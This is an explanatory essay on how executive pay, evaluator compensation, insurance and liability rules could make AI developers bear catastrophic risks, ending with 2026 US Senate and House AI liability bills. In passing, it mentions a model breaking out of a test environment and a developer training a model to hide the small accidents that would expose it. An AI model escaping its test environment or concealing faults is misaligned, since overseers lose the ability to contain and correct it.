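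Edmans and Liu don't recommend that the manager hold equal fractions of the debt and equity at most companies. Once a company can repay its lenders, a manager who works harder adds nothing to the value of its debt, so shares usually do more to encourage effort. They favor more debt where bankruptcy is likely or where the manager's effort can raise what creditors would recover. The insurer AIG moved in this direction after its government rescue by tying 80% of the value of its new long-term bonus units to its junior debt and the rest to its shares.

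If a manager holds both shares and debt in the company, the mix also adjusts automatically. As the company gets into trouble, its shares lose value faster than its debt, so debt makes up more of the manager's wealth when caution matters most.

### Evidence from pensions and deferred pay

Sundaram and Yermack studied 237 large American companies from 1996 to 2002. They counted only pensions as inside debt because few companies disclosed deferred pay at the time. They estimated each company's distance to default, the number of standard deviations by which the value of its assets would have to fall for it to default. This distance averaged about three, and was 0.3 to 0.4 higher when the CEO's ratio of inside debt to equity exceeded the company's ratio of debt to equity, as it did in about 13% of cases.

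If asset values followed a bell curve, a rise from 3 to 3.35 would cut the yearly chance of default from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 2,500. Defaults are more common than a bell curve implies, so these odds show the size of the effect only roughly. CEOs with larger pensions also tended to invest less, but that relationship was too weak to measure reliably.

Better disclosure from 2006 let researchers test whether inside debt predicted how banks fared in the financial crisis. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2010), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, compared 371 American banks. The average CEO had about $3 million of inside debt and $41 million of shares and options. At the end of 2008, the estimated chance of default within a year was 1.05 percentage points lower where inside debt relative to equity had been one standard deviation higher in 2006, a large difference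 given the average chance of 3.21%. Banks with more inside debt were also less likely to fail by 2011.

van Bekkum (2016), in *Inside Debt and Bank Risk*, found a similar pattern at 319 banks where the CEO or chief financial officer had some inside debt. The average bank's shares lost about 53% between July 2007 and March 2009. The loss was about 8 percentage points smaller where the CEO's inside debt was one standard deviation higher. These banks had also borrowed less through short-term loans just before the crisis and wrote down fewer bad assets during it. The caution had a price, because banks with little inside debt had gained more in the years before.

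Bennett and colleagues found no relationship at banks with more than $100 billion in assets. One explanation is that the CEOs of such banks are so well paid that a change in the mix of their pay hardly affects them. This makes the evidence harder to apply to the largest AI companies, whose founders are far richer than most bank CEOs.

### Whether cautious people chose cautious pay

These studies compare managers who had different pay, but nobody assigned the pay at random. A cautious board may hire a cautious CEO, offer a generous pension and avoid risky loans. The pension would then reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Bank examiners had already given better ratings to banks with more inside debt in 2006, which fits either explanation.

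Another problem with deferred pay is that managers often choose how much of their salary to defer, and a manager who expects the bank to fail has good reason not to leave money in it. Managers have less choice over their pensions, and van Bekkum found that banks whose CEOs had any pension lost about 9.5 percentage points less of their share value than other banks.

van Bekkum also tried to isolate cause and effect by using the CEO's age. Pensions grow almost automatically as a manager gets older, so age predicts inside debt, and van Bekkum argues that it has no other consistent effect on risk. When he used only the differences in inside debt that age could explain, most of the CEO results lost statistical significance. Bennett and colleagues used age together with state income tax, since deferring pay saves more tax for a CEO who works in a high-tax state and retires elsewhere. Their result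 survived.

The tax rates are probably the better guide, because older managers may simply be more careful. But the test combined the two measures, so its result depends partly on age.

In *Better Safe than Sorry?*, Srivastav, Armitage and colleagues (2018) studied 101 acquisitions by American banks between 2007 and 2012. CEOs clearly influence such decisions. When a CEO with more inside debt announced a deal, the bank's shares tended to fall and the estimated value of its debt tended to rise, but their combined value did not clearly change. These banks became safer afterwards, and the estimated cost to taxpayers of backing them fell. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious CEO or board could explain both the pay and the deals.

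Managers can also weaken the link themselves, because many deferred-pay plans let them choose the investments that determine their payout. *Abandon ship* reports that in bad times, managers of American public companies tend to loosen the connection between their inside debt and the company's shares, and that those who do so take more risk.

This is decent evidence that inside debt is correlated with caution, but weaker evidence that it causes caution. The causal evidence also concerns only the risk of default, which is a loss to lenders.

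### Deferral and clawback

Deferral means holding back a bonus for some years and cancelling it if the results are bad. Clawback means taking back a bonus already paid. Both are meant to stop managers from collecting rewards before a hidden risk appears, as the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers did.

Neither would deter the manager in the earlier bonus example, who expected about $9.4 million over five years from a strategy with a 2% yearly chance of losing $2 billion. If the company held back every bonus until the end of the fifth year and cancelled them all after a loss, the manager would still expect about $9.0 million. Cancelling bonuses can reduce the reward for gambling to zero but not below it, so the manager has a reason to refuse the strategy only if the company can also take pay earned from other work.

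A rare disaster may also come too late to affect a manager's bonus. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, the chance of one within four years of a bonus is about 8%, and within eight years about 15%. If the annual chance is 0.1%, those figures fall to about 0.4% and 0.8%.

The form of deferred pay also matters. Deferred cash is inside debt, but deferred shares still have a convex payoff. In the two-project example, a manager who must keep 1% of the shares until the project ends still prefers the risky one.

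Bank rules rely heavily on deferral. European Union law requires banks to defer at least 40% of a senior banker's bonus for at least four years, and to pay at least half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments. In October 2025, British regulators cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers from as long as eight years to four. Bennett and colleagues note that in the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to prohibit bank pay that encourages inappropriate risks. The regulators proposed detailed rules in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither.

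Since 2023, an American clawback rule has required listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of accounting errors in the previous three years, even if the executives did nothing wrong. But the rule would not apply to executives' bonuses at a company that reported its profits accurately until a disaster, because the company made no accounting error.

It is hard to tell how much these rules have reduced risk, because governments also made banks hold more capital after 2008, which could also have made them safer.

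### Pay tied to the price of default insurance

Investors can insure a company's debt by buying a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company defaults. The price rises when investors think default is more likely or expect to recover less afterwards. In *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking*, Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro (2010) propose cutting bank executives' pay when this price goes up.

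In the two-project example, insuring the whole debt should cost nothing if the company takes the safe project. If it takes the risky one, lenders lose 40 half the time, so a fair price for the insurance is 20. Suppose a manager owns 1% of the shares, and the company deducts 1% of the cost of insurance from the manager's pay. The safe project is then worth 0.20 to the manager, and the risky one 0.15 (0.35 − 0.20). The manager chooses the safe project, as with inside debt, but doesn't have to wait years for the pay.

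Tying pay to the price of insuring a bank's debt works only if investors notice the danger. At 18 large American financial institutions, the average price began to rise in the second quarter of 2007, about half a year after the institutions' market value started to fall relative to their assets. A year later, insuring $10 million of their debt cost about $280,000 a year, up from about $20,000. The scheme would have cut bonuses in 2008, but not those for the years when banks were building up the risk.

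Bolton and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's price with the industry average, so that a general rise in prices wouldn't penalize a careful bank. But this would also spare bankers who all took the same risk. An expected government rescue could also keep the price low.

Shareholders may not want the scheme. They could promise lenders a cautious manager, borrow cheaply, and then quietly rewrite the manager's contract. Deposit insurance also protects them from paying for extra risk. Bolton and colleagues give another reason in the version published in 2015, which is tail risk that outsiders can't observe. They therefore think regulators may have to require such pay.

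Their own evidence that pay affects these prices is thin. They studied 27 banks that disclosed their CEOs' pensions and deferred pay in 2007. At banks where deferred pay was above the median relative to equity, the price of insurance fell about 2.6% more than at the others. They didn't control for other differences between the banks, and pensions alone had no clear effect.

### Personal liability

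Personal liability can reach a manager's savings and home as well as past bonuses, so it can make a gamble worse for the manager than doing nothing. Deferral and clawback often can't. The New England bankers whose family wealth was more exposed ran safer banks.

A manager can get around such a rule by moving property to relatives or buying liability insurance from an insurer that can't check the manager's decisions. Full liability may also drive away the people with the most to lose, who would have had the strongest reason to be careful.

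Since 2016, British law has also allowed courts to imprison a senior banker for up to seven years for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. The threat of prison deters a manager who has no money left to pay, but prosecutors have to prove that the manager knew of the danger and behaved far worse than a reasonable person would have, which is difficult when many people contributed to the decision.

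### Harm that is in nobody's pay

All these designs work by making managers share losses that shareholders or lenders bear. Most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on outsiders instead. In the launch example, the company has assets of $100 billion and a 99% chance of earning $20 billion, but a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Suppose a manager owns 1% of every claim on the company, debt as well as shares. The manager's expected result, in billions of dollars, is

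0.99 × 0.20 − 0.01 × 1.00 = +0.188.

The manager expects to gain $188 million from a launch that costs society an average of $30.2 billion. The manager would have to be liable for $50 billion to bear 1% of the total loss of $5 trillion.

Inside debt, such as an unsecured pension, gives managers a reason to limit the size of a disaster that shares do not. Pension holders and victims are paid from the same remaining assets, so the pension is worth more if the harm is smaller. After $5 trillion of harm, a $50 million pension would pay about $1 million. If containment reduced the harm to $500 billion, the pension would pay about $10 million, while the shares would be worthless in both cases. But at a 1% chance of disaster, the expected value of that extra $9 million is only $90,000, whereas a manager with 1% of the shares would bear about $40 million of the $4 billion cost of containment in the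 earlier example.

Since no manager can lose $50 billion, a company would have to reduce the manager's possible gain instead. The launch could earn 20 or do 5,000 of harm, which is 250 times as much. A risk-neutral manager whose own loss from a disaster was 250 times the gain from a success would approve exactly the launches that are worthwhile for everyone. With $50 million to lose, this manager could receive no more than $200,000 for a successful launch. Few technology companies would pay a chief executive that way, and Edmans and Liu's point about effort suggests doing so could make the company less productive.

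### Executives at AI companies

Inside debt, such as a founder's pension, would change little at an AI company whose shares are worth far more than its debts. Its shareholders already bear most ordinary business losses, so the founders have little to gain from shifting those losses onto lenders. The problem is harm that exceeds the company's value, which a founder's pension would not cover.

In the delay example, a founder with $23 billion in shares would lose $230 million from a three-month delay that cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. To make the founder prefer the delay, a penalty would have to raise the founder's loss in a disaster above $46 billion, twice the value of the shares.

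A long holding period would be more practical. If executives could not sell their shares until several years after a model's release, they could not cash out before its dangers became clear. They would keep a large stake at risk, but owning the shares would still discourage them from accepting a costly delay.

A company could also tie bonuses to safety, but counting reported incidents would have the same faults as the injury rates at BP and Transocean. Paying for completed tests or secure systems might work better, but it could reward work that does little to prevent a catastrophe.

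### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Employees who test a model for dangers need different incentives than the people who build and sell it. Some writers on AI safety have proposed paying these evaluators entirely in cash, because a warning that stops a release could reduce the value of any company shares they held.

The researcher in the delay example had $5 million in shares and would lose $25,000 on average by recommending the delay. With $5 million in cash instead, the researcher would lose nothing. A company could go further and hold back $1 million of the cash for ten years, which the researcher would forfeit if the model caused a disaster. The delay would then be worth $5,000 to the researcher. But any other delay that reduced the risk by the same amount would also be worth $5,000 to the researcher, even if it cost customers billions, so plain cash is probably the better choice.

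A rich company could afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. Replacing $600,000 a year in shares for each of 100 evaluators would cost $60 million a year in cash, less than 0.05% of what Anthropic held before its IPO. A start-up short of cash would find this harder. Evaluators may also have shares from earlier years, so changing only their new pay would leave much of the conflict of interest in place. The company could let them exchange those shares for a broad investment fund, whose value would fall little if one model were delayed but a lot in a pandemic.

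Opponents of the proposal argue that owning shares makes an evaluator's warning more credible. If an evaluator stands to lose money by raising the alarm, colleagues have reason to believe the danger is serious. Colleagues may also trust someone paid like everyone else more than someone who seems like an outsider.

This argument is right about warnings but ignores the cases where evaluators don't warn. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash warn about 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. Evaluators paid in shares warn only when they are very sure, so they warn about 50% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones.

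| | Cash pay | Pay in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 90 | 50 |
| False alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that a warning is correct | 33% | 74% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if nobody warns | 1.4% | 5.4% |

A warning from an evaluator with shares is more than twice as likely to be correct as one from an evaluator with cash pay. But evaluators with shares miss five times as many dangerous models, so the lack of a warning from them is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. If a false alarm leads only to a few weeks of extra testing, a company worried about catastrophes should prefer the evaluators with cash pay.

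The answer changes if executives ignore any warning that is more likely wrong than right. They would then dismiss all the first group's warnings and release all 100 dangerous models, while the second group would stop 50. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance what a warning will trigger, such as a second team's review before release. The evaluator's sincerity then matters less, because the response doesn't depend on persuading the executives.

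Another suggestion is to pay evaluators a large prize when a warning proves correct. But a successful warning may prevent the disaster that would have proved it right. The prize would therefore work better for faults that a second team can reproduce safely, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, than for predictions about what a model might do after release. It would also exclude evaluators who can't afford to work without a salary while they wait for a prize.

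Cash pay removes an evaluator's reason to stay quiet, but the executives who decide whether to release the model would still own shares.

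## Making companies pay for risks beyond their assets

No executive owns enough to bear more than a small fraction of a $5 trillion loss, so changing executives' pay can't close the gap between a company's interests and the public's. Economists and lawyers have proposed several ways for lawmakers to make the company pay before anyone gets hurt, or to make someone else pay what the company can't.

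| Device | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | Owners, by putting money into the company | Before it starts |
| Compulsory insurance | The company pays premiums and the insurer pays victims | Premiums before an accident, claims after |
| Extra damages for smaller accidents | The company | After a small accident, ideally before a large one |
| Shared residual liability | Rival companies | After a disaster |
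| Government indemnity | The company pays fees and the government pays victims | Fees before a disaster, claims after |
| Unlimited shareholder liability | Shareholders | After a disaster |

### Minimum assets

The simplest remedy is to bar a company from a dangerous business unless it has at least a set amount of assets. In his 2005 article on this requirement, Shavell assumes that people either have the money or don't. The minimum then keeps out the poorest, who would take the least care, but doesn't change the behavior of those who qualify.

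In the care example, the company with assets of 100 takes no care, and its accidents cost society an average of 50. If its activity brings a benefit of 20, the company goes ahead although it shouldn't. A minimum asset requirement of 1,000 would stop it, but would also stop a company with the same assets whose activity brings a benefit of 60 and is therefore worthwhile even without care. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. A company with assets slightly below the possible harm takes almost the right amount of care, so keeping it out would lose a useful activity and prevent very little damage.

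Companies can raise money more easily than the individuals in Shavell's model. He cites work by Pitchford in which a minimum asset requirement leads owners to invest more in the company, and the company then takes more care. If the owners of the company with assets of 100 put in another 900, its spending on care would rise from nothing to 3.2, and its chance of an accident would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500.

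The money also has to stay in the company. Owners could otherwise borrow against it, as the New York taxi owners did, so a regulator would have to keep checking debts as well as assets. A minimum asset requirement works only for harms that a solvent business could pay for, such as the unplugged wells covered by the Texas bonding rule. It would not work for a $16 trillion pandemic, which would cost more than nine times Anthropic's market value in November 2026.

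### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets a company pay for harm that exceeds its assets. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. A precaution that reduces the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would save $100 without insurance, but would reduce the premium by $500.

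If the premium for full cover equals the expected harm, p(x)h, the company's costs equal the total costs to society. In the care example, even the company with assets of 100 would then spend the socially optimal 6.4 on care. This works only if the insurer can see how much care the company takes and can pay all of h.

If the insurer can't see how much care the company takes, compulsory insurance can be worse than no rule. With full cover at a fixed premium, the company with assets of 1,000 would cut its spending on care from 3.2 to nothing. Shavell adds that paying the premium leaves the company with less to lose. He finds that a minimum asset rule may then be better. An insurer can limit the problem by making the company pay the first part of any claim.

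Insurers may never inspect rich companies. Most of the laws Shavell examined let a company count its own assets towards the required amount. A developer with $131 billion could then meet a $100 billion requirement without buying a policy, so no insurer would inspect it. Lawmakers who want insurers to check on developers would have to require developers to buy outside insurance regardless of their assets.

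### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Insurers have sometimes audited companies, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. They have also underpriced risks to win business, and encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout tries to explain when insurance makes companies safer. Something must already be making companies careless, or the insurer has nothing to correct. The insurer must then prevent more losses than insurance causes by making companies less careful.

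Trout thinks insurers have the most room to correct companies' incentives where an accident could hurt a very large number of outsiders, because customers do little to punish a company for harming outsiders. AI developers fit this description well. They may be unable to pay for a disaster, they are racing each other, and some of their founders are probably overconfident. Safety research also helps rivals that didn't pay for it, so each company does too little of it.

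It is more doubtful that insurers would do the work. Trout doesn't expect a suitable insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover. He recommends requiring only a few leading developers to insure, and only against catastrophes, preferably through a single insurer they own together. He would not let a developer use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. He thinks a broad requirement for small policies would be worse. Such policies would mostly pay for routine harms, and insurers competing for thousands of customers could win business by asking fewer questions.

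A jointly owned insurer has no rival to undercut it, but it has little money beyond what its members put in. If five developers each provided $100 billion, the insurer could pay about 3% of the cost of the pandemic. It would also decide, in effect, who may build advanced AI, since no developer could operate without its approval. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a business interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

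Schwarcz and Wolff, in a 2025 paper that Trout cites, are more pessimistic. They doubt, based on experience with cybersecurity, that liability and insurance will do much for AI safety. The comparison is discouraging because hacking is far easier to insure than an AI catastrophe. Hacks happen often enough to give insurers useful data, and each usually costs little compared with an insurer's capital.

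Many insurers have so far tried to avoid covering AI risks. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for almost any claim connected with AI, for policies that cover executives and professional mistakes. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies from January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and may push them to demand safer models or promises of compensation from developers. They matter less for catastrophes, which insurance policies typically exclude already.

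### Charging for a disaster through smaller accidents

Weil, one of the law professors who criticized the Illinois shield, proposes making developers pay for uninsurable disasters before they happen. If a small accident showed that a developer had been risking a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages to the ordinary award, based on the risk of the larger disaster. The developer would then pay while it was still solvent and the courts were still working.

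Suppose that each year a developer with $131 billion has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion cyberattack and a 0.01% chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic. The part of the pandemic's cost that it couldn't pay averages about $1.6 billion a year. To collect that amount through damages for cyberattacks, which happen one year in ten on average, courts would have to add about $16 billion to each award.

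The effect on care depends on how courts set the extra damages. The table shows how much the developer and the public would save each year if a precaution halved one or both risks. In the third column, the extra damages are always $16 billion. In the fourth, the court recalculates them from the developer's actual risks.

| What the precaution halves | Public's saving | Developer's saving, fixed award | Developer's saving, recalculated award |
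|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the cyberattack | $50 million | $843 million | $50 million |
| Chance of the pandemic | $800 million | $7 million | $800 million |
| Both chances | $850 million | $850 million | $850 million |

A fixed award would make the developer spend far too much on preventing cyberattacks and almost nothing on measures that prevent only the pandemic. The developer could train its model to stop causing the small accidents that get it sued without removing the fault behind them. It would also have a much stronger reason to hide an attack, which would cost it $17 billion instead of $1 billion. The public would then lose a warning while most of the danger remained.

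Weil's answer is to add punitive damages mainly where the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. This would remove most of the reward for suppressing accidents unrelated to catastrophe, but it would do nothing about a developer whose models cause no small accidents beforehand.

The recalculated award has the right effects, but a court would have to estimate one developer's chance of causing a pandemic. An estimate ten times too high would add $160 billion to the award, more than the developer owns. The U.S. Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this award is about sixteen times the compensation.

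### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, if one leading developer could not pay all the damages it owed, the others would have to pay the rest. American reactor owners already share the cost of a nuclear accident in a similar way, up to a limit. The rule would give developers a reason to watch each other, and they understand the technology better than most insurers or officials do.

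Suppose five developers each have assets of 1,000 in the care example. Each spends 3.2 on care and has a 1 in 500 chance of an accident that does 5,000 of harm. If one of them has an accident, that developer and the other four each pay 1,000. Victims receive the full 5,000 they are owed, compared with 1,000 under ordinary liability.

The rule does little to make a developer more careful, because its own accident still costs it 1,000. Any improvement has to come from its rivals. If they could make it spend the proper 6.4, its chance of an accident would fall to 1 in 2,500, which would save the four of them 6.4 in total, or 1.6 each. If inspecting it costs 3, inspection is worthwhile for the group, but no rival would pay for it alone to save 1.6. They could overcome this free riding by setting up a joint inspectorate, much as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.

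A joint inspectorate would also give competitors a place to discuss their plans. They might agree to release dangerous models more slowly, which could be the best result of the arrangement, but they might also agree to raise prices or set standards that newcomers can't meet. A competition authority would find it hard to allow the first kind of agreement and catch the second. Leaving newcomers out of the scheme would also be risky, because a start-up with almost no assets could cause a disaster and leave everyone else to bear the losses.

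The five developers in the example would all go bankrupt. If the harm were 50,000 instead of 5,000, they would pay a tenth of it. Real developers might be able to pay less than their accounts suggest, because a disaster caused by one company's model could drive customers and investors away from the others too.

Joint insolvency also weakens the rule when developers are racing each other. Tan's model requires liability to fall only on whoever deploys an unsafe system. If a disaster would bankrupt every developer, each would lose as much from a rival's disaster as from its own. The rule would then give a developer no extra reason to let its rival go first, unless the developers used their new interest in each other's safety to agree on a slower pace.

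### Government indemnity and a price for risk

A government can promise to pay for harm beyond what a company owns and charge the company a fee. If the fee equals the expected unpaid harm, the company bears the full cost of its risk in advance. In the care example, the company with assets of 100 would pay a fee of 4,900 times its chance of an accident. It would spend 6.4 on care, reducing the fee to about 2.

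The fee changes the company's behavior only if it falls when the company takes more care. A flat fee would repeat the mistake of American deposit insurance. The main difficulty is therefore estimating the risk. In a separate 2024 proposal, Trout suggested that the government survey experts, including the developers, and use a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Developers probably know the most about their models, but they would pay less if they persuaded others that the risk is low.

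An estimate that is too low does more damage than one that is too high, at least in the care example.

| Government's estimate of the chance of an accident | Care chosen | Actual chance | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true figure | 2.2 | 1 in 295 | 19.1 |
| Correct | 6.4 | 1 in 2,500 | 8.4 |
| Ten times the true figure | 11.0 | 1 in 25,000 | 11.2 |

One reason to set fees on the high side is that underestimating the risk leaves most of the danger in place, while overestimating it wastes some money on precautions. But a fee that is much too high could stop a useful product altogether.

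Charging in advance also works for the risk of human extinction, which no payment afterwards can cover. The government wouldn't need to promise anything in return, because a tax on the risk would give developers the same incentive to take care. But nobody can say with much confidence what the tax should be. If the law valued 8 billion lives at only $1 million each, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would cost a developer $8 billion a year. A one-in-a-thousand chance would cost $8 trillion a year, which amounts to a ban. Serious people's estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by more than this factor of 1,000.

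### Unlimited liability for shareholders

Hansmann and Kraakman would remove the limit on shareholders' liability for accidents. If a company couldn't pay its victims, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall, in proportion to their stake in the company. Lenders still couldn't collect from shareholders, because they can charge for risk when they make the loan.

In the launch example, the shortfall after a disaster is 4,900 and the company's assets are 100. An investor with $1,000 in the company would lose the $1,000 and owe another $49,000. At a 1% risk, the expected loss is $500, while the expected profit is $198. Investors who understood the plan would sell their shares or demand that the company cancel the launch.

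Under proportionate liability, each shareholder owes only a fixed proportion of the company's debts, so investors don't need to know how rich the other shareholders are. This answers much of Jensen and Meckling's argument for limited liability. California made shareholders proportionately liable until 1931, so the rule doesn't make it impossible to raise money. Unlike a minimum asset requirement, proportionate liability also leaves capital free for other uses until a disaster happens.

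Shareholders could escape liability under this rule by selling their shares when they heard of an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed claims, or when managers first knew that such claims were likely, if that was earlier. That would stop investors from avoiding liability by selling at the last minute. They could still sell years before a hidden danger appeared, though a buyer who suspected the danger would pay less.

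Collecting the money would be harder. Shares would tend to move to people with few other assets, to foreign investors whom American courts can't easily reach, and to companies set up to hold nothing but the shares. The federal regulator struggled to collect even the much smaller sums that bank shareholders owed in the 1870s. After a $16 trillion pandemic, someone with $10,000 in Anthropic shares at November's price would owe about $93,000. A founder with 1.4% of the company would owe about $222 billion, roughly ten times the value of the founder's shares.

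Courts could collect only a small part of that, but the founder would still lose everything. Unlimited liability might therefore do more to make wealthy owners careful than to compensate victims. It would have less effect on owners with little besides their shares, and it would put some ordinary savers at risk through their pension funds.

### The proposals in Congress

The bills that American lawmakers discussed in the autumn of 2026 mostly deal with whether victims can win a case, not whether a company can pay. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and users of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

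The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the main federal law against hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Users would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

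The rule for developers resembles negligence. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged senators at a September 30 hearing to adopt strict liability instead. He also warned that criminal laws written for people may require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent.

Other proposals would make it easier to sue. An earlier bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In the House, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 7, 2026).

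Three senators also negotiated a broader bill that would give developers a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions.

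The talks had stalled by September 29. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On October 7, the committee's senior Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

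Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported in November that Democrats planned bills on liability and independent testing, including further work by Trahan. President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year.

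Of these proposals, the power to block a release would do the most to address harms beyond a company's assets, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. The prison sentences in the Hawley and Murphy bill don't depend on it either, but the bill covers only hacking. The other bills could make a developer pay for a $1 billion cyberattack when it otherwise might not. They would add very little to what it pays for a $16 trillion pandemic, since their reported terms don't include compulsory insurance, payments by rivals or any claim on shareholders.

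### Liability or direct safety rules

Critics of wider liability argue that it would stop useful work. In the launch example, a company that had to pay for all the harm would cancel the launch even if the benefits to customers made it worthwhile for society. Insurance and legal costs could also burden start-ups more than the largest developers. Roll Call reports that most Republicans on the subcommittee at the September hearing were more concerned about falling behind China.

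Supporters can reply that a company facing full liability will often still launch its product, but more safely. If the company must pay for all the harm and can make the product safer by spending 6.4 on precautions, it will do so and still expect to gain about 11.6. It gives up a worthwhile product only if precautions are too expensive or ineffective and it can't charge customers for enough of the benefit. The reply is less convincing about competition with China, because American liability would not slow a foreign developer that has no assets or customers in the United States.

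Direct safety rules are a more serious alternative. Shavell argued earlier that they work better than liability when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. All three conditions hold for catastrophic AI risks, so critics of liability can argue that it fails where the potential harm is greatest, while its supporters can argue that regulators won't know what to require.

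In Shavell's 2005 model, the government relies on asset and insurance requirements because it can't see how careful anyone is. If it could, it would require the right amount of care instead. Supporters of compulsory insurance have to explain why an insurer would see more than a regulator when both would examine the same tests and security measures. Their best answer is that an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the danger, so it has a strong reason to look closely. That answer holds only for losses up to the insurer's total assets, because any loss beyond that costs the insurer nothing more.
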